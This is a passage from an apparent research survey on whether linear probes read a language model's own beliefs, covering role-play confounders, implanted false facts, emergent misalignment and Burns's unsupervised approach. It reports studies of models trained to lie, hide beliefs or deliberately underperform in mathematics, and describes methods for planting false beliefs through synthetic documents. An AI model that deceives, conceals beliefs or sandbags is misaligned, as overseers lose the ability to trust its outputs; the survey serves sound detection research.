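- *Honesty component*, by Zou and colleagues, contrasts the same statements after an instruction to be honest and after one to be untruthful, and takes the main direction of difference.
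- *Honesty classifier*, by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, fits a logistic regression to nearly the same data.
- *Incentives*, also by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, uses characters who have a reason to tell the truth or to deceive.
- *Did you lie?*, by Cooney and colleagues, puts that question to the model after its reply and reads the activation over its "Yes" or "No".
- *Contradictions*, by Cundy and Gleave, uses pairs of replies that repeat or contradict information in the system prompt.
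- *Helpful?*, by MacDiarmid and colleagues, needs only one question, "Are you a helpful AI?", answered both ways.
- *Deceptive?*, by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, does the same with "Are you being deceptive?", but with the sign reversed, because that had worked better in their tests.

Here are the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. "Separate prompts" means that each answer follows the prompt that produced it.

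| Probe | Separate prompts | Shared persona | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain facts | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| Facts in chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Honesty component | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Honesty classifier | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Incentives | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
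| Did you lie? | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Contradictions | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Helpful? | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| Deceptive? | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Most of the probes look good when the two answers follow separate prompts, but the honesty classifier, *Did you lie?* and *Helpful?* fall below chance when both answers follow the character's prompt. When the researchers placed both answers after the assistant's prompt instead, the average AUROC of all ten probes was 0.798, compared with 0.676 after the character's, and *Did you lie?* rose from 0.328 to 0.991. The drop below chance is therefore not just a result of changing the prompt for half of the answers.

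Every earlier probe except *Deceptive?* fails on compliance, ranking a wrong answer in the right brackets above a right answer in the wrong brackets. The honesty classifier also fails on likelihood, where the honesty component, *Contradictions* and *Deceptive?* are weak. *Deceptive?* fails on persona belief, where plain facts and *Incentives* are weak. The odd results for *Deceptive?* come largely from its sign. Flipping the sign changes its scores to 0.357 on likelihood, 1.000 on persona belief (Nora) and 0.044 on compliance (the brackets), so it too passes on persona belief and fails on compliance.

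Llama's failures on Nora are surprisingly rare, so most of these probes don't seem to track the persona's belief, at least when the prompt merely mentions it. Obedience looks like a better explanation, and von Klinski and colleagues suggest that it accounts for part of the trouble with the shared prompt. But it can't explain everything, because *Contradictions* has the worst score of all on compliance, 0.032, and the best score of any earlier probe with the shared prompt, 0.901. A probe that tracked only obedience would have scored near 0 on both. The model may treat keeping to a format differently from keeping to a character.

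The results from the Gemma models make the pattern even harder to interpret. With the same training data each time, the facts-in-chat probe scored 0.791 on Nora in Llama, 0.000 in Gemma 3 and 1.000 in Gemma 4. In Gemma 4, *Did you lie?* scored at least 0.99 on all three confounder sets but only 0.171 with the shared prompt, so a confounder that those sets don't test must have lowered its score there. Von Klinski and colleagues expect more confounders to be found.

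### Training on disobedient answers

The new probe starts from the facts-in-chat recipe, with statements about chemical symbols as a third subject, and adds *forced-opposite* questions. In one, the system prompt tells the model to answer "No" to everything, and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data include both "Yes" and "No" as replies, with "Yes" labelled honest. The model puts more than 99 percent of the two replies' combined probability on the wrong one, so the true answer in these examples is both disobedient and unlikely. Among the ordinary statements, the true ones are the likely ones, so a probe that followed likelihood or obedience could not fit both sets.

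The changes contributed differently in Llama:

| Version | Shared persona | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain facts, read over the statement's last token | 0.607 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same, read over the token that ends the turn | 0.898 | 0.465 | 0.164 |
| Facts in chat | 0.885 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| With forced-opposite questions | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Reading a different token produced most of the improvement on the characters but did not fix compliance. The forced-opposite questions fixed compliance and added another nine points on the characters. A version without the chemistry statements did equally well, so adding chemistry did not cause the improvement.

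Von Klinski and colleagues say that the perfect confounder scores are unsurprising, because they designed the training data to produce them. The scores on the characters are better evidence. The training data contain no characters, so the probe had no chance to learn to tell an assistant's voice from a phrenologist's, though it might still respond to the difference. With the shared prompt, the probe scored 0.900 in Gemma 3 and 0.988 in Gemma 4.

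The probe did worst on characters from fictional worlds. For the wizard, who is asked questions like whether a winged horse is a living animal, the AUROC was 0.892 in Llama and 0.693 in Gemma 3. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that the training text describes these worlds so fully that facts about them become entangled with facts about the real one. Another possibility is that the questions don't make clear which world they are about, and the wizard's answer is true in the books.

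The new probe's results are the best evidence so far that a linear probe can track the default assistant's belief while the model speaks as a character. However, the probe could instead be reading what a well-informed person would think.

### Why similar training gave different results

Both studies used Gemma 3 27B, and forced-opposite questions have much the same purpose as opposite-day prompts. But Lampinen and colleagues' probe reversed on chakras, while von Klinski and colleagues' probe mostly kept working when the model played astrologers and flat-earthers. In line with the second result, Sturgeon and colleagues found that prompting a model to play a character barely changes truth-probe scores. However, they placed the statements in the user's turn, where the model is not the one asserting them.

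The length of the role-play may explain the difference. A one-line system prompt names a character, whereas in the chakras conversation the model speaks in character over many turns. Von Klinski and colleagues tested only single exchanges and list longer conversations as future work.

The questions also differ, in that Von Klinski and colleagues used only ones that the assistant answered correctly, whereas Gemma got 22 percent of the chakras questions wrong before the conversation began. A model may be easier to sway on subjects where it is less sure, so some of the reversed scores could reflect a change in a weakly held belief.

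A third difference is which token each probe reads. One reads the word "Yes" or "No", and the other reads the token that ends a full sentence. In Llama, the choice of token alone changed the shared-persona score by 29 points. Running the new probe on the chakras conversation would directly test these explanations.

### Persona coordinates as a remedy

Probes may pick up features peculiar to their training data, and one remedy is to limit the features they can use. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) describe each activation by its position relative to a set of characters. They had small Llama models play eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor and a gatekeeper, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower and an archivist. They averaged the activations over each character's replies to the same questions and used the top principal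 components of these averages as coordinates. A probe trained on the first three coordinates has three weights to fit, compared with thousands for an ordinary probe. It usually did better than an ordinary probe on datasets it had not been trained on, but sometimes did worse on the dataset it had been trained on.

Mahadik and Skapars tested deception and sycophancy, not truth. Their deceptive characters mislead by leaving things out, so everything they say may be true. A sincere flat-earther says false things but is frank, like the whistleblower, so coordinates that describe what kind of character is speaking could make a probe less likely to flag his claims.

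Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, tried the method on larger models, with less success. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe on three persona coordinates averaged 0.639 on datasets it had not been trained on, compared with 0.732 for a probe on full activations. They also tested a single persona direction, the difference between the average deceptive and average honest character. In one dataset of questions about hazardous subjects, nearly all the lies are claims not to know an answer that the model knows. At layer 20, the persona direction scored 0.148 on this dataset, so it ranked honest answers above lies.

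They added four characters who deny knowledge they have and six honest counterparts. The new direction averaged 0.916 across datasets in Llama and also beat ordinary probes in Mistral and Gemma, but not in Qwen. However, adding randomly chosen characters could produce equally large gains in Llama. On the hazardous questions, a direction built from the ten new characters alone was detecting the words "I do not know". It flagged 88 percent of the lies and 95 percent of the honest denials, but none of the honest claims to know.

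Al Zami and colleagues could check this because many of the lies and honest denials use exactly the same sentence. On those replies, the main persona directions scored between 0.71 and 0.72 in Llama. The usual range for random directions extends to 0.733, so the persona directions did no better than random directions can.

A direction computed without characters did better. An AI assistant wrote 60 questions that the model can answer and 60 about unrecorded details of real places, which nobody can answer. The researchers followed every question with the same denial, then subtracted the average activation for the unanswerable questions from the average for the answerable ones. On identically worded replies, this *knowledge direction* scored 0.793 in Llama and 0.840 in Mistral, where random directions reach 0.755. It barely exceeded the random range in Qwen and did not exceed it in Gemma, where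 there were only 34 lies to test on.

The direction measures whether a model has an answer, not which answer the model believes, so it could detect a character feigning ignorance but not one insisting that the Earth is flat. The lies and the honest denials also answer different questions, so the direction may partly reflect the topics of those questions.

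## Characters and beliefs trained into the model

A prompt leaves a model's weights unchanged, so the knowledge stored in them remains. Training changes the weights, so if a developer trains a model to give false answers, the truth may still be represented in its activations, or the training may have overwritten it. The model's answers can be identical in both cases, but a probe that reads the model's own belief should give different results.

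### Models that err when they see a name

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic mistakes when it contained "Bob". Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small, specialised dataset. They fine-tuned each of eight base models separately on 12 sets of two-choice questions, which produced 96 "quirky" models. On addition problems, for example, Bob accepts a total whose first digit is one too high, such as 21 + 34 = 65. He puts a city in the northern hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich, and he calls a product review positive if it contains any of 2,000 positive words.

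On Alice's prompts, the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so a probe trained there could learn to read either. On Bob's prompts the two often differ. Mallen and colleagues measured how well probes trained on Alice recovered the truth from Bob's prompts:

share recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers from his own prompts, and the ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained to predict the right answers from Alice's prompts. The best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs, recovered 89 percent of the gap between them. In a harder test, the researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The floor was 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87. The best probe reached 0.79 and recovered 75 percent of the gap.

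In the middle layers, probes trained on Alice kept tracking the right answer when Bob's name appeared, but in later layers they sometimes followed Bob's answer, which the model was about to give. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer at which a probe did nearly as well on its training questions as it did at its best layer. This rule doesn't require any examples of the model going wrong.

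Before the experiments, Mallen and colleagues considered three ways a model might store the characters' answers. It might represent only the answer of the character in the prompt, which would make the truth unreadable whenever Bob was present. It might represent both characters' answers all the time. Or it might always represent the truth, or some typical person's view, and adjust its output at the end to suit the character. Probes could read the truth on Bob's prompts, which counts against the first possibility. Probes trained on Bob's answers also did not simply switch to Alice's when her name appeared, which suggests that these models compute both answers whichever character is named.

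Contrast-consistent search rarely switched to Bob's answers, even in late layers, but it was less accurate from the start. When the researchers trained it on Alice's easy questions, it recovered 54 percent of the gap on Bob's hard ones, but only 15 percent when they trained it on all the questions, including Bob's. With the same change, the top principal component fell from 54 to 36 percent. These drops make methods that need no labels much less appealing. A possible reason is that the mixed data contain additional consistent features, such as whether the named character would accept the answer.

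The results also depended on how the questions were worded. In Mistral-7B, CCS recovered 67 percent of the gap when every question had the same format and none of it when the format varied. It recovered 52 percent when the varied questions all ended by asking whether a statement was factually correct. Logistic regression on contrast pairs was less affected by varied formats, falling from 87 to 83 percent.

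These results are encouraging for labelled probes, but Bob is a very simple character, with only a name and one rule per dataset, and each model had to learn only two characters. Mallen and colleagues think it is implausible that a model has a readable set of beliefs for every person it knows of in every context. Alice's answers are also the ones a competent person would give, so the probes could have been detecting what the model predicts a human would believe.

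It is also unclear whether a model trained to give wrong answers still believes the truth or only contains information about it. Cooney and colleagues note that a model trained to say the sky is green might be lying, might believe it, or might have learned the response as a reflex. They surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to lie or hide something, and found limited evidence that these models held the beliefs they were supposed to conceal.

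They then trained 13 models whose written reasoning stated the hidden belief. One kind of model reasons that the user is female, uses feminine French word endings, and denies knowing the user's gender when asked. Detectors with a median balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85 on prompted lies fell to between 0.50 and 0.65 on these models, where guessing would score 0.50. Only a judge that read the reasoning did well, at 0.82, partly because the researchers had used the same reasoning to verify the beliefs.

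The probes that Hollinsworth and colleagues later built for such denials reached a median AUROC of about 0.91 across eight models. They trained a separate probe on the activations of each fine-tuned model, which may have helped, although their probes also differed in other ways. The models' self-reports also had a median of 0.91. All the probes were weakest on a model that deliberately underperforms in mathematics, scoring between 0.60 and 0.64.

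### Facts implanted by prompting, editing and training

Researchers sometimes want a model to believe a falsehood, for example to see how it would behave if the falsehood were true. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested three ways of implanting false beliefs, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B. The 24 false facts ranged from plausible news to blatant errors, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Another false fact was that cakes bake best at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

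- *Prompting*: Claude wrote 20 system prompts arguing for the false fact, and the researchers kept the most effective one.
- *Mechanistic editing* changes the particular weights that link a subject to a fact.
- *Synthetic document fine-tuning* trains the model on 40,000 generated articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat the fact as true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

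The researchers trained a standard truth probe on 200 true and false answers to general-knowledge questions, then applied it to questions that offered both the implanted answer and the real one. When prompting or training on documents had implanted the fact, the probe usually scored the implanted answer as true and the real answer as false, unless the fact was blatantly wrong. Mechanistic editing did poorly on this test and most others.

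The probe gave similar results for the prompted and document-trained models, but the models behaved differently when challenged. Slocum and colleagues told the models that their training had included something false and that they should answer according to what they actually believed. Prompted models often stopped affirming the implanted fact, while document-trained models mostly continued to affirm it. The document-trained models also maintained it through four rounds of debate with another model, and longer reasoning rarely led them to abandon it.

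The prompting result suggests that the probe may track the answer expected in the conversation rather than the model's own belief. A system prompt that argues for 450°F makes that the expected answer, whatever the model would say elsewhere, so a probe that tracked expected answers would reverse just as this one did. But the model might also have briefly accepted a persuasive argument, since someone can believe a claim and still abandon it when challenged.

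Another way of reading activations gives a different result for facts stated in the prompt. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) translated a model's middle-layer activations into words and measured how strongly "false", "wrong", "mistaken" and similar terms came up. In an ordinary Qwen3-8B, these terms came up much more strongly when the prompt stated a false fact than when it stated no fact. In a model trained on documents about that fact, they came up weakly, but they came up strongly for false facts the model had not been trained on.

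The standard probe made prompted falsehoods look true in one study, while the word-based reading made them look false in the other. The prompts may explain the difference, since Slocum and colleagues used persuasive ones and Sutradhar and Roger only stated the claim between two tags. The studies also used different models and instruments, and nobody has applied both instruments to the same prompts.

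Sutradhar and Roger also trained a single model on documents about thousands of facts, placing a prompt that stated the relevant fact before each document. When they gave this model a new false fact in the same format, it usually acted as if the fact were true, and the word-based reading stayed low. On simple questions, it treated the fact as true without citing the prompt 86 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the original model. However, it abandoned the fact more easily when challenged than a model trained on documents about that one fact did, so a low reading does not guarantee a firm belief.

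### A stricter probe for implanted falsehoods

An ordinary probe might classify an implanted falsehood as true even if a better probe could tell it apart from a true fact. To test this, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 facts that they had not implanted. They trained an *adversarial probe* on 59 of these 60 topics, with the implanted falsehoods labelled as false, and tested it on the one left out. To succeed, the probe needed a single direction that separated the implanted falsehoods from true facts, whether or not those facts had been implanted.

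The probe detected most of the falsehoods, including most of those from document training, but missed the most plausible ones. It missed all the document-trained facts about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five about earlier news. For the later events, the model had no previous knowledge that could have survived the document training.

An adversarial probe may be detecting something other than disbelief. Slocum and colleagues broke one such probe into simpler features and found that some responded to hypothetical scenarios and others to how normal a text seemed. Their generated documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe could have used this difference. They also implanted true facts to rule out a probe that merely recognised synthetic documents, but a document presenting a surprising falsehood may still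 read differently from one presenting an ordinary truth.

After document training, the standard probe follows what the model now says and defends, not what is true or what the model treated as true before. A probe for the model's default belief should do this. But a probe for predicted human belief would change in the same way, because 40,000 documents in which bakers recommend 450°F also teach the model that bakers recommend 450°F. Separating the two would require documents that report a fact and also say that the public refuses to accept it.

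Training on repeated falsehoods can also change what probes find inside a model, even when no one is trying to implant a particular belief. *Layer of Truth* (2025) studied models that continue their original training on partly corrupted text, and found that probed beliefs often flip abruptly from one saved version to the next. Some flips coincided with corruption in the middle layers, so reading those layers, which worked for Bob, would not protect against the problem in those cases.

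### When the true fact survives

Training on harmful examples in one narrow area, such as bad medical advice, can make a model give harmful or hostile answers on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) found that training on harmless falsehoods can have the same effect, and used a truth probe to investigate why.

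They took 12 recent facts that Qwen3.6-27B knew and trained it on a false version of each in two ways. For the *instructed* version, they generated answers under an instruction to assert the falsehood and never admit that it was false. For the *immersive* version, the instruction described a world in which the falsehood was true, along with its consequences. They removed the instructions before training, so the model learned only from questions and answers. Afterwards, they measured how much of the original belief remained:

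surviving belief = [average score of true statements − average score of false ones] / spread of scores on unrelated statements

A positive value means that the probe still ranks the true fact above the falsehood, and a negative value means the reverse. All the models trained on the instructed version asserted the falsehood. But the higher the value, the more often the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, with a correlation of 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on another. Immersive training left most models with a negative value, and for 11 of the 12 facts it caused less misalignment than instructed training.

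The probe's scores predicted behaviour unrelated to the facts themselves, so they were probably measuring something that affects the model's behaviour. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suggest that the model becomes misaligned because it learns to assert what it doesn't believe. A correlation across twelve points can't establish this, and another experiment in the same paper complicates their explanation.

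In that experiment, they trained models on wrong answers in mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport. More blatant errors made the models more misaligned, and in mathematics the share of misaligned answers rose from 4 percent to over 60 percent. The probe, however, increasingly failed to separate the trained kind of error from the truth. The evidence that the models retained the correct knowledge came from their probabilities on multiple-choice questions, which still favoured the right answers. The probe therefore found a strong surviving belief in the highly misaligned models of the other experiment, but a weak one in this experiment.

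The misalignment may also depend on superficial details. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few well-behaved examples seemed to remove it almost immediately, but that this effect was largely due to differences in the length of the training answers.

### Fifteen characters from the past

A character brings a whole set of beliefs, and the model already knows what many famous people believed. Sturgeon and colleagues used ten historical figures, among them Darwin, Marie Curie and Thucydides, and five types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each one they generated 120 false statements that the character would probably have believed and 120 on similar topics that the character would have rejected. They tested Llama 3.3 70B and, in less detail, Qwen 3 8B, and changed the models in five ways:

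- A *system prompt* described the character's identity, era, style and limits of knowledge.
- *Biographical examples* gave up to 32 questions with first-person answers about the character's life, without a name.
- *Role-play fine-tuning* used 300 answers that Claude had written in the character's voice.
- *Character training* began with a short written account of the character's voice and worldview. The model learned to prefer answers that fitted this account over its ordinary ones, then trained on descriptions of itself that it had written as the character.
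- *Emergent misalignment* came from training on bad medical advice, with no historical character involved.

Llama identified itself as the character every time with the system prompt and 98 percent of the time after role-play fine-tuning. The biographical examples worked about half the time, and more often for famous people than for obscure ones.

To compare the probe's scores between models, the researchers rescaled them:

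calibrated score = (s − F) / (T − F)

Here s is the probe's score for a statement, and F and T are its average scores for ordinary false and true statements in the same model, so the calibrated score is about 0 for an ordinary false statement and about 1 for an ordinary true one. The *lift* is how much a false statement's calibrated score rises after training. The researchers fitted a new probe to each fine-tuned model, in case training had changed the direction that separates true from false.

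They also tested how firmly the models held the claims. In one test, they inserted a false claim as the model's own reply, then wrote, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In another, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. The table gives the results for Llama.

| Training | Lift | Defends the false claim | Reasons from the false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play fine-tuning | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
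| Character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After role-play fine-tuning, the model sounded like Darwin but usually withdrew his mistaken claims when challenged, often while staying in character. It defended true statements from Darwin's era much more often, so it was not just giving in to every objection. Across the 15 characters, it defended true statements from the character's era 65 percent of the time, the character's mistaken beliefs 14 percent, and falsehoods the character would have rejected 0.5 percent.

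In the same models, probe scores also correlated with behaviour on individual statements. The models defended about 7 percent of the mistaken beliefs with probe scores one standard deviation below the average, and 27 percent of those with scores one standard deviation above it. The correlation was weak, at 0.21, but it was positive for 14 of the 15 characters.

The three lifts are less comparable than they look in the table. The first two concern what historical people believed, while the last concerns denials of historical atrocities and praise for those responsible, where the probe's scores rose most. Plain factual errors, such as the claim that Paris is the capital of Germany, had a lift of only 0.01. The figure for character training, 0.124, may also measure something slightly different, because the paper elsewhere gives the same number for the difference between the two kinds of false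 statement at an earlier layer.

The behavioural tests do not measure belief alone either. The misaligned models defended false claims at high rates in every category, including the plain errors that the probe scored almost the same as before. Some of this must come from a tendency to defend whatever the model has just said. That tendency doesn't explain all of it, because the misaligned Llama defended 56 percent of misaligned falsehoods but only 35 percent of true statements.

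Sturgeon and colleagues tested whether more training could explain the misaligned models' results by training a model to be Ada Lovelace with the same recipe and the same number of examples, 7,049. Her mistaken beliefs rose by 0.17 in Llama, compared with 0.44 for the atrocity statements in the misaligned model. The Lovelace model defended its claims 3 percent of the time, and the misaligned model did so 46 percent of the time. The type of training therefore makes a large difference, although 0.17 is well above the 0.05 in the main experiment.

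### How character training changes the truth direction

Character training is the hardest case to interpret. At layer 56 of Llama, it turned the truth direction a long way: the cosine similarity between the old and new probes was 0.40, compared with 0.58 for emergent misalignment and 0.82 for role-play fine-tuning. A similarity of 1 means the probes point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. At the same layer, the new probe scored the character's mistaken beliefs 0.20 higher, relative to the rejected falsehoods, than before training, while the original probe showed an increase of only 0.04.

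A new probe might have picked up the topics of a historical period instead of truth. Sturgeon and colleagues therefore removed the direction that best distinguished believed from rejected falsehoods, and 61 percent of the effect remained. They also kept the original probe's direction but recalculated the averages F and T for the trained model, which gave a larger difference of 0.39. The shift is probably real, but its size depends heavily on how it is measured.

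Character training also made the model 37.5 percentage points more likely than the base model to deny modern truths that the character's era rejected. The new probe scored these truths lower too, but the original probe did not. Prompts, biographical examples and role-play fine-tuning had no significant effect of this kind.

The more thoroughly a model is trained to play a character, the less clear it is whether the character's beliefs are separate from the model's own. If a model consistently gave Darwin's answers without being prompted to, Darwin's beliefs would be its default beliefs. Sturgeon and colleagues kept the character's system prompt in place when they evaluated the character-trained models, so their main results don't show whether the character's beliefs had become the default.

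### A large gap and a tiny lift

Sturgeon and colleagues also report a *protection gap*, which seems at first to contradict the small lifts:

gap = (change in score of believed falsehoods) − (change in score of rejected falsehoods)

At layer 56 of Llama, it was 0.93 for role-play fine-tuning, 0.86 for system prompts, 0.56 for character training and 0.46 for biographical examples. It was positive for nearly every character. From these figures alone, a reader might conclude that role-play fine-tuning changed the model's beliefs almost completely, and more than character training did.

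The raw changes show why that would be wrong. These are from layer 30:

| Statements | System prompt | 32 biographical examples | Role-play fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, character believed | −0.91 | −0.50 | −0.07 |
| False, character rejected | −1.88 | −1.38 | −1.67 |
| True, accepted in the era | −1.61 | −1.84 | −1.00 |
| Protection gap | 0.97 | 0.88 | 1.60 |

None of the scores rose. After role-play fine-tuning, scores fell by 0.07 for the character's mistaken beliefs and by 1.67 for the rejected falsehoods, so almost all of the 1.60 gap comes from the fall in the rejected falsehoods.

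The gap is also measured in the probe's raw units, while a lift of 1 is the whole distance from an average falsehood to an average truth. Suppose that ordinary falsehoods score −6 and ordinary truths 4, and that a role lowers both by 2, to −8 and 2. A believed falsehood falls from −2 to −3.5 and a rejected one from −2 to −4. The gap is −1.5 − (−2) = 0.5. On the calibrated scale, the believed falsehood rises from (−2 + 6) / 10 = 0.40 to (−3.5 + 8) / 10 = 0.45, a lift of 0.05, while the rejected one stays at 0.40. The role has reliably lowered rejected falsehoods more than believed ones, but has barely moved the believed ones towards the score of an average truth.

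After role-play fine-tuning, the character's mistaken beliefs scored 0.43 on this scale in the real data, still closer to false than to true. Statements that were both true and accepted in the era scored 0.86.

At layer 30 of Llama, the gap depends only partly on the character. The character's own life, given as 32 examples, produced a gap of 0.88, compared with 0.67 for examples from the other characters' lives and about 0.33 for encyclopedia-style facts. Most of the effect may therefore come from a historical setting, which makes old-fashioned claims more fitting regardless of who holds them. In Qwen, however, only the character's own biography produced a clear gap.

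The layer-30 results also warrant caution. Sturgeon and colleagues trained their original probe on plain sentences and then applied it to sentences in chat format. In Llama, the probe ranked true chat-format sentences above false ones with an AUROC of 0.92 at layer 56, but did no better than chance at layers 24 to 30. The layer-56 results and the behavioural tests are therefore better evidence that role-play is shallow.

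### Why role-play looks shallow in some studies and deep in others

Prompted role-play produced small changes, whereas Lampinen and colleagues saw truth scores reverse in some conversations. Several differences between the studies could explain this, and the researchers have tested some of them.

| Possible explanation | What the studies tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Statement in the user's turn or the model's | Sturgeon and colleagues scored their statements again in the model's turn | No significant change |
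| Prewritten or self-generated conversation | Lampinen and colleagues replayed a script, then let the model write its own replies | Scores reversed both times |
| Topic of the questions | Lampinen and colleagues compared general facts with the conversation's topic | Only scores on the topic reversed |
| Training of the probe | Lampinen and colleagues trained probes with and without reversed-answer prompts | Scores reversed with both |

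Given the second scoring, the choice of turn is unlikely to explain the small shifts. But that scoring used whole statements rather than the "Yes" and "No" answers that Lampinen and colleagues scored.

The work on historical characters used only prewritten test statements. Nobody has checked whether Darwin's errors would score higher if the model had just produced them itself.

The result on topics suggests a more promising explanation, that the scores may depend on whether the model has discussed the claims being scored. In the chakras conversation, the model asserts the claims that the probe later scores, whereas a prompt that says "You are Charles Darwin" doesn't mention the aether. Speaking as a character for many turns is apparently not enough if the character never discusses the claims. The biographical examples fill up to 32 exchanges with first-person answers, and none of the average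 scores for false statements rose, although these examples established the character only about half the time.

The results from Slocum and colleagues fit this explanation. Their prompts argued for a particular falsehood and reversed a standard probe's scores in Llama 3.3 70B, the same model in which prompts describing a character had little effect. The studies' results therefore can't differ only because Gemma is easier to sway than Llama. But the two Llama experiments used different probes and layers, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the prompt's content.

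Researchers have only partly tested how a probe's training affects its results. Lampinen and colleagues' probe reads a one-word answer, while Sturgeon and colleagues trained theirs on plain sentences and read it at the end of a statement. Neither group ran its probe on the other's material.

The two studies also measure different things. A reversal means that the false answer to a question now scores above the true one. The lift is how far false statements have moved on average, without comparing each one with its own denial. Whether a claim changes sides also depends on how close to the boundary it started, so a small shift could flip one claim while a larger shift left another still counted as false. A direct comparison would require having the model argue for the aether as Darwin over many turns, then scoring both the claim and its denial.

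## Could the model's own belief be picked out as models grow more capable?

In December 2022, Burns argued that once a method could find truth-like features at all, most of the work might be done. CCS has no preference between what a model believes and what a human would say. But he thought that even a very capable model would contain so few truth-like features that researchers could look at each one in turn. His argument has four premises:

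1. The model consistently represents only a few truth-like features.
2. Researchers can find and list all of them.
3. The model's own belief is on the list.
4. Researchers can tell which feature it is without labels.

Burns expressed the remaining difficulty in bits. Picking one feature from a list of N takes log₂ N bits, because each bit halves the list. He usually imagined one to three bits, or two to eight features, and thought that even ten bits, or 1,024 features, would not be very different.

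The plan is attractive because people can reliably label only the questions they can answer, while a method that uses no labels treats all questions the same way. Success on questions people can answer would be some evidence that the method also works on questions they can't. Christiano liked this feature of the approach, but pointed out that a language model's training text is at human level, so the model may handle the two kinds of question differently even if the method doesn't.

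### How many truth-like features there are

Burns expected a model to work out whether a statement is true and whether a human would think so, since both help it predict text. He doubted it would routinely work out whether Bill Gates in particular would agree, unless prompted to.

Farquhar and colleagues think the list would be much longer. It is useful for a model that predicts internet text to represent superstitions and the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people. These beliefs are consistent under negation, and they speculate that the beliefs would also satisfy any further consistency requirements a future method added.

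One reader of Burns's argument thought the number could be astronomically larger. Suppose a model stores each fact along a separate direction, with 1 for the fact and −1 for its denial. Any probe that gives each direction a weight of 1 or −1 will then give every fact and its denial opposite scores. Three facts allow 2³ = 8 such probes, one for each way of accepting or rejecting them, and 300 facts allow 2³⁰⁰. The reader thought real models were more likely to store facts in groups, such as the claims that Democrats accept and Republicans reject. But groups combine in the same way, so ten of them allow 1,024 probes.

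Another reader replied that a network can't contain exponentially many features, because its number of parameters limits how many things it can compute. This reader was counting quantities that the model computes, while the first was counting directions that a probe could find. Burns's premise requires only that the number of computed quantities be small. But CCS searches among directions, and a low loss does not show whether the model computes what the probe has found or the probe has assembled it from parts.

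The evidence on what models compute is mixed. Steele and colleagues found that models use the same kind of internal slot for a believed colour and a real one. This suggests that models work out an individual's belief when it is relevant to the text and don't keep a permanent feature for each person, which supports Burns's view about Bill Gates. Political groups are a harder case, because much text is written by people who never state their politics, and a model can predict the rest of the page better if it infers the author's leaning.

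The number of features a researcher has to tell apart also depends on the questions. Democrats and Republicans agree about the boiling point of water, so a list of features made from chemistry questions could be short even if the model represents both groups' politics. A probe chosen using those questions could then behave unpredictably on a question about taxes.

### Finding all of them

Burns suggested building the list by finding one truth-like feature, then searching for another that has a low loss and scores uncorrelated with the first one's, and so on.

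The features most worth separating are highly correlated. If a model's own belief and its prediction of human belief agree on 95 percent of a balanced set of yes-or-no questions, their correlation is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, so a search for uncorrelated features that found one would miss the other. Searching only for different directions could instead produce a list full of duplicates. Roger's 20 probes were at right angles to one another and still gave nearly the same answers. Separating the candidates requires questions on which they disagree, and finding such questions is much of the original problem.

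A search among linear probes could also miss features that a model stores in a more complicated form. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024), Zhu and colleagues' study of mistaken story characters, reports that small neural networks with one hidden layer read beliefs from attention heads more accurately overall than linear probes did. The researchers took this as a sign that some of the information has a more complex structure. CCS can train probes of this kind, and Burns reported that in preliminary experiments they did about as well as linear ones but less reliably. A more flexible probe can also produce more of the arbitrary sortings that Farquhar and colleagues' theorems permit, which would add useless entries to the list.

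### Whether the model's own belief is on the list

Burns argued that a model with superhuman knowledge would represent the truth of claims that no human can judge. If a prompt contains many questions that the model can answer and people can't, each followed by the right answer, a good predictor should predict the right answer to the next question too. To do this, the model has to represent which answer is true, because the speaker's truthfulness helps predict what comes next. Even without such a prompt, a model might assign some probability to a truthful and very knowledgeable speaker having written the text, and represent what that speaker would say.

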